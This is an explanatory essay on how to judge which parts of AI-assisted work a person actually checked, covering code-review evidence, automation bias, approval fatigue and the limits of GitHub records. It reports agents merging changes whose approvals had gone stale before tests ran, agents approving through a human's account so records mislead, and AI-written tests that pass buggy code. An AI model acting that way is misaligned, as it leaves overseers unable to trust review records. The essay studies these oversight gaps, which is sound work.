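# How to tell which parts of joint human-AI work a person actually checked

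## What does it mean to have checked something?

People now sign off code, legal filings and research papers that AI systems largely wrote. The person who signs has usually done something, such as setting the task, reading some of the result or correcting a line or two. But the signature applies to the whole work and doesn't show which parts the signer examined. A colleague, judge or regulator who wants to know has to infer it from other evidence, such as approval records, edit histories, activity logs or the signer's own account. The problem is older than AI, since senior lawyers sign juniors' briefs and professors put their names to analyses they never reran. AI makes it more pressing because it can produce finished-looking work much faster than anyone can examine it.

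The value of that evidence depends on what "checked" means, and people use the word for several different acts. Suppose an AI coding agent, a system that writes code, runs commands and edits files for a developer, proposes a change of 300 lines. Forty lines are retry logic, which decides what happens when a request to another server fails. Eighty are a database migration, a script that alters how the system stores its data. Twenty are configuration and 160 are tests. The change arrives as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch of a project into another. Colleagues can discuss it before the merge. The reviewer opens every file, comments once on the retry logic, edits two configuration lines, runs the tests, sees them pass and approves the change. The review takes six minutes, which leaves little more than a second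 per line even if the tests ran instantly.

A reviewer may have checked the retry logic but not the migration, so it helps to ask about each part separately. A part is any unit that someone can check independently of the rest, such as a range of lines, a citation, a factual claim, or a step in a proof.

### From writing a line to approving it

The reviewer wrote two of the 300 lines. Those edits are good evidence that the reviewer paid attention to those two lines of configuration, but weak evidence about the rest. Writing a line also isn't the same as checking it, since people often write wrong lines. Authorship can quickly become hard to separate, too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one pull request may combine human scaffolding, a generated implementation, generated tests and later human repairs, and that labeling the code's origin does not verify it.

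A person can open a file without reading it, or read it without understanding it. According to GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*, reviewers can mark each file as "Viewed", which collapses the file and advances a progress bar. A reviewer can set that mark after twenty minutes of close reading or without scrolling down. The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers used to have to understand unfamiliar code, because otherwise they could not get a non-trivial change to work. A reviewer who receives an AI-written change that has already passed its automated tests does not have to understand it, and can accept it while wrongly believing they do. Spinellis connects this to the "illusion of explanatory depth", the finding that people think they understand mechanisms far better than they do. The original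 experiments asked students about sewing machines and can openers, so applying the finding to database migrations is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

Running the tests seems to be the reviewer's strongest check, but how strong it is depends on whether the tests are independent of the code, and here the same agent wrote both. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how this dependence affects the tests' ability to catch faults. They had five language models write solutions to benchmark programming tasks, kept incorrect solutions, favouring those with the faults that were hardest to expose, and then asked the models for tests. A test caught a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them after the faulty code in the same session, and about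 25% when it worked from the task description alone.

In both conditions the tests executed roughly 95 to 99% of the lines, so a test suite can run nearly every line and still miss most of the faults. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that models working from buggy code wrote many tests that passed on the buggy code and failed on the corrected version. Only about 3% of their tests caught the bug by failing on the buggy code and passing on the corrected version. Konstantinou and colleagues used small or older models and deliberately hard faults, so a current agent may well do better than 14%. But the tests can still pass when the code and the tests share the same wrong idea of what the code should do.

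Approval comes last. A GitHub comment attaches to a line, a range of lines or a file, but "Approve" applies to merging the proposed changes as a whole, so it covers the migration and the retry logic equally.

### A check is for something

A lawyer who looks up a case cited in an AI-drafted brief, and finds it, knows that the AI system did not invent the case. The lawyer still has to read the opinion to find out whether it supports the argument. Someone who has done only the lookup can truthfully say "I checked the citation" even if the brief misstates the law. Similarly, a team can test whether a script that migrates customer records runs without crashing, whether it preserves every record, or whether they can reverse the migration. These are separate properties, and a test of one may be useless for the others.

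Statisticians make this point precise with the idea of a severe test of a claim, one the claim would probably have failed if it were false. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) treats severity as a property of a specific test with respect to a specific inference and some data. In its example, the observed average is 103. The claim that the true average exceeds 101 passes with a severity of 0.91, but on the same data the claim that it exceeds 103 has a severity of only 0.5.

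To check part of a piece of work is to examine it in a way that would probably have exposed a given kind of error, had it been there. This definition draws on the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo. Mayo (2004) argues that an error is probably absent if there was a very high probability of detecting it had it existed, and nobody did. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, asks that the test should probably have found the claim false "just if" it is false, which also excludes a test that finds every claim false. Mayo writes about statistical hypotheses, but the reasoning extends fairly easily to a claim such as "this migration loses no data".

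This definition depends on what would have happened if the work had been different. Suppose the migration had silently dropped every customer's phone number. If the reviewer would still have opened the same files, run the same passing tests and approved after the same six minutes, then the reviewer did not check for lost data, however long the file stayed on screen. The reviewer also commented on the retry logic. Suppose that logic had no limit on the number of attempts. If the comment was about how often the code retries, the reviewer would probably have noticed the missing limit. A comment about a variable's name would be poor evidence either way.

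Good intentions do not satisfy the definition. Mayo makes the same point about science, where it is not enough that someone "sincerely" tried to find flaws. A harder problem is that nobody can observe the counterfactual, because there was only one migration and one review, in which the reviewer either objected or did not. The usual workaround is to ask how often this reviewer or similar ones catch such errors across many reviews. That helps, but Mayo regards good long-run performance as necessary but not sufficient for severity. A reviewer who catches most migration errors may have been distracted during this review.

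### How much an approval is worth

The definition turns into arithmetic with two numbers. The detection rate, d, is the probability that a reviewer objects to a part that contains an error of the kind in question. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that the reviewer objects to a part that is in fact correct. A wrong part therefore gets through with probability 1 − d, and a correct part with probability 1 − f. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

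odds of being correct after approval = odds before × (1 − f) / (1 − d)

If one migration in ten contains a serious error, the odds that this one is correct start at 9 to 1. With d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, approval multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.40, or 2.375, which raises them to about 21.4 to 1. That leaves a 4.5% chance of a serious error.

Doctors do the same calculation when a test for a disease comes back negative. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* gives the formula for the odds of disease, which is the reciprocal of the one above, and notes that a ratio of 1 makes a test uninformative. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says that, for a negative result, a ratio of 0 excludes the disease and a ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value.

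In reviewing, the ratio is 1 when d equals f. This is rubber-stamping, where the reviewer is no more likely to approve correct work than wrong work. If the work starts with a 10% chance of error, these are the risks that remain after different reviewers have reviewed it.

| Reviewer | d | f | Chance of error after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Rejects half of everything at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
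| Catches one error in five | 0.2 | 0.05 | 8.6% |
| Catches three in five | 0.6 | 0.05 | 4.5% |
| Catches nine in ten | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The reviewer in the second row sends back half of all changes. If they reject good and bad work at the same rate, their approval gives no information about whether a change is good, even though they look strict and a manager might take the rejections as proof of care.

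Coverage, the share of parts a person actually examined, matters because d applies to one part and one kind of error, not to a whole pull request. Suppose each of the four parts in the example has an independent 10% chance of containing a serious error. Before any review, the chance that at least one of them does is about 34%. A reviewer who checks the retry logic at d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, and approves the other three parts without checking them, lowers that only to about 30%. Checking all four to the same standard would lower it to about 17%. These figures are invented to show the mechanism. Estimating d takes many reviews of work with known errors, not a single six-minute review.

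### Feeling thorough, looking thorough and catching errors

People tend to confuse three senses of thoroughness: how careful the reviewer feels, what the reviewer visibly does, and whether the reviewer catches errors. Only the third is d.

A person's confidence in a piece of work is a poor guide to whether they have checked it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study of people solving problems with AI, reports that on one problem 80.0% of participants were confident they could prove the solution correct, but only 47.8% were correct. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 programmers, in which those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

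Surveys in which people describe their own habits have this weakness too. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many reported checking AI output, for example against other online sources. This is evidence that people know AI makes mistakes and believe they look for them, but it doesn't show what share of the mistakes they catch.

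A person who honestly and accurately reports checking one part of the work carefully may not have checked another part with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved some type of agent action without close review. Such actions include running commands and reading files, and their effects may never appear in the code, so there may have been more to check in the example than the 300 lines.

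The reviewer's open files and single comment may overstate how much was checked, but a sparse record can also understate it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cautions that maintainers may inspect a pull request without leaving a traceable comment. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners what most often convinces them that they have verified a change enough to approve it. For AI-written changes, 55.2% chose their own reasoning through critical cases, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. Project records rarely capture that reasoning, so an outsider is unlikely to see what most often convinces reviewers to approve AI-written changes.

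A reviewer can miss errors without being lazy or dishonest. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking it oneself, and experiments have found it in settings from cockpits to clinics. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) starts from a 1998 definition that covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer accepts an agent's summary that a migration is reversible even though the script plainly deletes a column. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when every test passes and the reviewer never asks about the case that has no test.

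Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish people who never consult easily available contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the system anyway. They would not call a mistake automation bias if no contrary evidence was available, and an unreasonable workload can also make the term inapplicable. If an employer allows six minutes to check 300 lines, the employer may be mostly at fault. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier work in which undue trust became more likely as automated output became harder to verify, which is a concern for the migration.

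### What depends on the answer

Knowing what someone has checked is most immediately useful for deciding where to spend a second review. A team with one spare hour gains little by repeating a check that somebody did well. In the example, the team should probably spend the hour first on the migration, where a mistake could destroy data and there is the least evidence of any check, and then on writing a few tests from the specification without looking at the agent's code.

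Responsibility is harder to assign, because the agent executed the change and the reviewer decided on it. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines this split between executor and decision-maker, which it takes from an earlier classification of 29,585 agent pull requests. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of reviewers named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, about twice the share for human-written changes. An organisation may decide that whoever approves a change answers for all of it. That is a workable rule about who bears the consequences, but it does not make the reviewer any more likely to have looked at the migration.

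Companies also make claims of oversight to customers, courts and regulators. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and found that the literature often invokes human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. A company that employs the six-minute reviewer could announce that a human reviews every AI-written change before release. The announcement is true if "reviews" means that a person opened the files and pressed Approve, but the company does not yet know whether it is true if "reviews" means that somebody would probably have noticed the missing phone numbers.

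## Why do people approve AI work they have not checked?

The six-minute reviewer approved a migration that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody had checked. Trained and well-meaning people do the same thing in experiments, so the cause may not be laziness. Psychologists noticed this behavior long before language models existed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people an imperfect automated aid in a simulated flight task, and the participants made errors of both omission and commission. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the researchers' explanation that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have.

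Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) put more weight on attention. People with several tasks tend to shift attention away from whatever a machine seems to be handling. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed the evidence from clinical decision-support systems, which offer doctors diagnoses, warnings or suggested treatments.

How often people accept wrong output varies a lot. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible,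 and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

### Experiments with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians were given the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half were given versions with deliberate errors in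 three of the six cases.

Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That average includes the three cases with no inserted error, so if those cases were unaffected, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Because the comparison group had good advice rather than none, part of the gap may be due to the flawed-advice group missing that help, and not to their believing something false.

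*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included a group without AI, which helps separate the errors AI caused from those people would have made anyway. Participants solved seven short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short rationale either way. People working alone got 45.8% right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct, but only 31.5% when it was wrong. The chatbot's wrong answers therefore led some people to miss puzzles they would have solved alone.

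The earlier formula for the value of an approval applies here if following the chatbot's answer counts as approving it. Participants who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers (d) and 7.3% of its correct ones (f). The ratio (1 − f) / (1 − d) is about 1.16, so acceptance was very weak evidence that an answer was right. The table shows the same calculation for all three experiments, assuming that half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, which is roughly what the design produced.

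| Condition | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers | Chance that an accepted answer was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 54% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 52% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 48% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 52% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 62% |

Most of these rows are close to 50%, which is what rubber-stamping would give. The exception is the last row, where participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected about twice as many wrong answers as the comparison group. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, we can't tell which helped.

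Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI system's answer without critically evaluating it. The rates at which people followed the chatbot only partly support this, because its wrong answer was the one people were inclined to give anyway, and those working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Someone who thought hard, reached the tempting answer and found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use.

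Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers.

### What everyday users say

In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 890 people gave a usable answer to an open question about whether, why and how they check AI output. Three-quarters said they check at least sometimes, but only 13% said "always", and 24% said rarely or never. The most common method, which a quarter mentioned, was to compare the output with another source, often through a search engine. A few compared answers from several AI tools, which helps less if the tools make the same mistakes.

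Many people who don't check said the task was unimportant. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool, and others said checking would use up the time they were trying to save. Several of these reasons are sensible. People who do check said they had seen AI systems make mistakes, that the work mattered, or that they would look foolish if they passed on something false. The answers date from May 2025, when the tools were weaker, and people may have become more trusting since.

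### How checking breaks down

AI output rarely looks wrong. Spinellis argues that a reviewer who thinks differently from a human programmer can often see the programmer's mistakes, whereas a language model produces probable-looking code even when the code is faulty. This matters because many people wait for something to look odd before they check. In the survey, 11% said they check when a result seems suspicious, absurd or contrary to what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this approach fails when the only errors are ones the user can't easily spot. For example, a migration that loses phone numbers can be short, tidy and well commented. Fluent text plausibly adds to the problem, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether confident wording makes automation bias worse. Asking the system to explain itself isn't a dependable remedy, since *Cognitive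 reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Reviewers can also accept code without the understanding that writing it requires, which makes omissions easy to miss. Someone who writes a migration by hand has to decide where the phone numbers go, but a reviewer can approve a finished script without noticing that it leaves them out. Spinellis expects junior programmers to be most at risk, because judging code takes much the same skill as writing it, and people who lack the skill tend to overrate themselves. The mammogram results fit this, although they concern a different kind of skill.

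People also approve AI work unchecked after a long run of output that turned out to be fine. A person who checks fifty answers and finds no errors reasonably concludes that checking is seldom worth the effort. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build this trust quickly. Rare errors are also harder to spot, even for people looking for them, which is a problem for any attempt to measure reviewers with planted errors.

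Some parts of a piece of work take more effort to check than others. Reading the retry logic takes a few minutes, but testing the migration properly may take an afternoon and a realistic copy of the customer database. If people trust output more when it is harder to verify, as Romeo and Conti report, the parts they leave unchecked will tend to be the difficult ones. A reviewer who has examined 80% of the lines may still have skipped the parts that carry most of the risk.

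When several people or tools are involved, a person may approve work because they assume it was checked elsewhere. The developer who set the task may expect the reviewer to examine the migration, while the reviewer assumes that the developer did so or that the passing tests cover it. The evidence here is indirect. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they check because they are responsible for the result or because their employer requires it, and Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they had money at stake. These findings are consistent with people checking more when a mistake would be theirs, but they don't show what happens when several people share a review.

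### Fatigue and the limits of attention

Coding agents can ask for approval many times an hour. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

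This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring d for this kind of approval, but it has limits. Each tester got only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than following the same people as they tired. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than they would at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Even so, fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because about 83% of testers who got the dangerous command early approved it.

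If attention runs out, asking for more approvals could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model of how this might happen. An automated guard gives each action by a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous one depends on n, the number of requests so far, and on C, the number the reviewer can handle before tiring:

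probability of catching it = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), once n exceeds C

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. With C = 25, the probability of catching one falls to 0.6 by the 45th request and to its minimum of 0.2 by the 65th. Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions. If the guard sends all of them to this reviewer, nearly half arrive after the probability has fallen to 0.2. Many of the 125 actions are harmless, and reviewing them uses up attention that the reviewer could have given to the dangerous ones.

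Sending fewer actions to the reviewer also has a drawback, because the guard then lets some dangerous ones through without review. In the simulation with a reviewer capacity of C = 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. When Turan doubled the capacity to 50, the best policy sent 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

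The risk scores came from simple rules and a real language model, and Turan labelled the actions by hand. No human reviewers took part. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and acknowledges that the conclusion that less review can be safer follows from that assumption. Turan's model also treats a fresh reviewer as perfect, but Anthropic's testers were far from perfect. Their results support the direction of the curve but not its shape. If real reviewers start out catching 17% of dangerous commands and fall to 5%, fewer requests would help, but reviewers would still miss most of those commands.

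The model also relies on the assumption that everyone agrees on which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about rules. It labeled 87 of them safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious role. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but a detection rate means little until someone decides what should count as an error.

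### Does a high approval rate prove neglect?

An approval rate depends on both how carefully people review and how much of the work is bad, so it can't show by itself whether they checked. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many are approving by reflex. They may be, but if 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, as would someone who refused 3% at random. If only 1% deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% and, judged by approval rate alone, look more careless than the average user.

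Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so these users don't approve everything they are shown. Users are likely to have opinions about a plan and may reject it just because they want something different, whereas most individual commands are routine. The contrast suggests that people save their attention for decisions that seem worth it. It doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous command among the routine ones, and the paid testers mostly did not.

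People supervise AI differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study, in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, so judging them by approvals alone may make them look more negligent than they are. Anthropic interprets this as new users approving each step and rarely needing to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

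That account is plausible, and it shows that fewer approvals need not mean less supervision. But part of the change may have other causes. Manual approval was the default setting, according to Anthropic's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so some users may just have got round to changing it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

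Interruptions are also hard to interpret. If a user stops the agent from deleting a table, that is good evidence that the user was watching at that moment, but another interruption may only mean that the user remembered an extra requirement. The experienced users did not interrupt in about 91% of their turns, either because they watched and were satisfied or because they were not watching. To tell these apart, we would need to know how often something went wrong in those turns and the user let it pass.

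### When not checking is reasonable

People have limited time, and a check that costs more than it saves is a waste of it. In rough terms, a check is worth doing when

chance of an error × chance of catching it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches 60% of errors. For a configuration line with a 2% chance of a mistake that would take an hour to fix later, the check saves about 43 seconds of repair time on average, so the reviewer should skip it. For a migration with a 10% chance of losing data that would take 40 hours to restore, the same check saves an average of 2.4 hours, so it would be worth doing even if it took two hours.

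Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to AI is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. Although their chatbot was wrong about half the time, participants who had it in the first experiment averaged about 51% correct across both kinds of puzzle, compared with 45.8% for those working alone. They followed it fairly indiscriminately and still did slightly better, with less effort. The advantage disappeared only in the third experiment, when people had money and feedback to motivate them. They got 63.3% right with the chatbot available and 64.2% on a puzzle without it.

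Deciding whether to skip a check requires a decent estimate of how often the work is wrong, and people who don't check have no good way to get one. They learn about the errors that cause visible trouble and count the rest of the work as successful, so their trust grows whether or not the work deserves it. An estimate that is right on average can also mislead. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its changes overall but in 10% of its migrations, a reviewer who relies on the average will skip checking the migrations, which need it most.

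Small risks also add up when decisions are frequent. Anthropic says that developers may have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission requests. Suppose one command in 100,000 would be disastrous, and a developer approves 200 a day without looking. Each approval is very unlikely to cause a disaster, but over a working year of 250 days the developer has about a 39% chance of approving at least one disastrous command. Reading every command may still not make sense, but adding some other protection does, such as running the agent where it can't reach anything valuable.

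Finally, the person who saves time by not checking often doesn't bear the loss. The reviewer who spent six minutes on the migration saves an afternoon by not testing it, but the customers lose their phone numbers. The reviewer's colleagues may also be worse off, because if they take the approval to mean that somebody has tested the migration, they have good reason not to test it themselves.

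## What do code-review records prove?

A colleague who wants to know whether anyone tested the migration will probably start with the pull request's page on GitHub. It shows the approval, the comments, the automated tests and the commits, which are saved sets of changes. *Who Approved This?*, a study by the technical lead of the London start-up Bashi AI, lists what these records contain and omit. An approval, for example, consists of an account, a version of the code, a state and a time. The table adapts the study's list to the six-minute review.

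| Question | What GitHub stores | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The account and the time | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Which version did they approve? | The commit that the approval names | Which files the reviewer read |
| What did they object to? | The comments and the lines they attach to | What the reviewer examined without commenting |
| Did the tests pass first? | Each run's result, times and code version | Whether the tests could have caught lost data |
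| Who merged it? | The account and the time | Whether a person, a script or an agent did it, and on whose instruction |

Code-review records don't show how well anyone checked the code. Developers often approve changes with "LGTM", short for "looks good to me". Chung and Hassan (2026) note in *Collaborator or Assistant?* that a 30-second LGTM and a thorough review look identical in a pull request's timeline.

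A rule can also merge a change automatically without anyone looking at it. The log often lists a bot as the account that merged, so Voss slightly overstates the case in *The Merge Is the Signature* by arguing that this leaves the same trace too. But the bot's name doesn't show who decided. Among 29,585 pull requests, Chung and Hassan found 54 merged by an automated account, 33 of them after a person had completed a review. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may still have set the rule that let them through.

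### An account is not a person

Bashi AI wanted its GitHub records to serve as evidence for a security audit. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main version of its product needed a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding routine bot updates, all 263 merges over the next two weeks met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from a Claude Code session using the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by the lead.

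In those 71 cases, the lead made some of the decisions and an agent passed them on, while agents made others themselves. The lead kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell them apart.

Two engineers' accounts approved the other 192 merges, and the lead asked both engineers how they review. One reported usually reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (a diff is the list of changed lines). This engineer's review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer then checks their findings and decides. The other engineer was asked about having read and understood every changed line, and rated their agreement 4 out of 5. Both were answering their own manager, so they may have overstated how thoroughly they review. The evidence also comes from a single company with a three-person engineering team, although the same problem could arise wherever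 agents work through people's accounts.

An approval can also hide a check that somebody made. One engineer reviewing two agent-built changes found a figure that would wrongly pass as valid, and approved both changes on the condition that someone fix it first. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary ones. The lead's account then merged both changes without the fix.

### When the code changes after approval

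Suppose the agent pushes one more commit to the migration after the reviewer approves. The approval is recorded against the earlier version, so it can't be evidence that anyone looked at the new lines. The records can prove that an approval came too early to cover a change, but not that the reviewer checked the code already there.

At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals in under three weeks because the code had changed since the review. The cancellations affected 84 of 332 pull requests, or about a quarter. In 29 cases the new commit only brought in the latest changes from the main branch, and in 26 somebody had added new commits on top. In the other 51, somebody had rewritten the branch so that the approved commit was no longer part of its history. All but one of the 84 pull requests got a fresh approval before merging.

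GitHub cancels outdated approvals only where a project has switched that protection on. On 14 October, an agent at Bashi AI merged seven linked pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds. An engineer had approved all seven, but the last six changed before the agent merged them, so their approvals were for older versions. The required test had not started on any of the six new versions. The tests passed afterwards, and an engineer approved the combined change before it reached the main branch, so no harm came of it. Anyone who later counts approvals in the project's history would still include those six.

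Two approvals may represent only one reading of the code. One of the engineers said that approving again after an update that left the diff unchanged took "close to zero effort". It is sensible to spend so little effort on an unchanged diff.

### Silent approvals before coding agents

Reviewers were approving changes without comment long before agents wrote them. In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) studied pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had reviews with no comments, which is the figure Voss cites. They were looking for signs of a superficial review, which they call the "LGTM smell", and a manual analysis found it 3.5 times as often in comment-free reviews as in commented ones.

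If that ratio holds across all the pull requests, about 87% of the superficial reviews had no comments. But superficial reviews could still be a minority of the comment-free ones. If 10% of the commented reviews were superficial, for example, then 35% of the comment-free ones were. The ratio may also be partly circular, because someone judging whether a review was superficial has little evidence when the reviewer wrote nothing.

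Gön and colleagues also found that pull requests without comments tended to have more commits after approval, a statistically significant difference. But there was no significant difference in how often developers reopened the associated issues, which they might do if a fix didn't work. That is weak evidence that silent approvals did no harm, because reopened issues capture only some mistakes. Reviewers may also comment least on the easiest changes, which would hide any harm from reviewing them badly.

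Graphite, which sells code-review software, reports a similar-looking number in *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review*. The match is a coincidence, because Graphite adds the 46% of merged pull requests that reviewers approved without comment to the 19% whose reviews contained fewer than three words in total. In 8.4% of merged pull requests, several reviewers approved and none commented. Each may have looked carefully or relied on the others.

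Some silent approvals are a formality. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) describes senior developers in industry who accepted each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process". Outsiders would have trouble telling those approvals from those where an expert read a small change and had nothing to add.

### What differs when an agent wrote the code

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma and colleagues compared reviews of agent-written and human-written pull requests. They started with 33,596 agent-written pull requests from GitHub repositories that at least 100 users had starred. Of these, 61.38% had no recorded review. Of those that were reviewed, 58.77% had comments only from AI agents, 10.14% only from people, and 31.09% from both. People therefore visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of all the agent-written pull requests.

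These numbers don't include human-written code for comparison, so they can't show whether people neglect agents' code in particular. Duma and colleagues therefore also looked at repositories in their data that had both kinds of pull request. There, 28.92% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 34.52% of human-written ones. The table converts their counts into shares of all pull requests in those repositories.

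| Recorded review | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI agents only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI agents | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human review | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in reviews about equally often in both columns. Review rates vary far more between projects than between human and agent authors. Outside the matched repositories, about 74% of the agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. An organisation that wants to know whether its staff neglect agents' code should therefore compare how often they review agent-written and human-written code in the same projects.

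People reviewed agent-written code differently from human-written code. They were much less likely to review it without AI agents also commenting. About 26% of their comments on agent-written code were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written code. Duma and colleagues class another 65.5% as "human review", compared with 93.6% for human-written code. That is 0.43 "human review" comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one.

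Even those comments may not reflect any checking. The "human review" class includes every human comment that isn't addressed to an agent or an automated tool, even "lgtm", "thanks" and "done". Duma and colleagues first tried to separate remarks about workflow from substantive feedback, but the two overlapped too much. An instruction to an agent, on the other hand, can be excellent evidence of checking. Someone who writes "@copilot fix the migration, it drops phone numbers" has plainly found an error, yet the comment would probably count as steering an agent rather than as human review.

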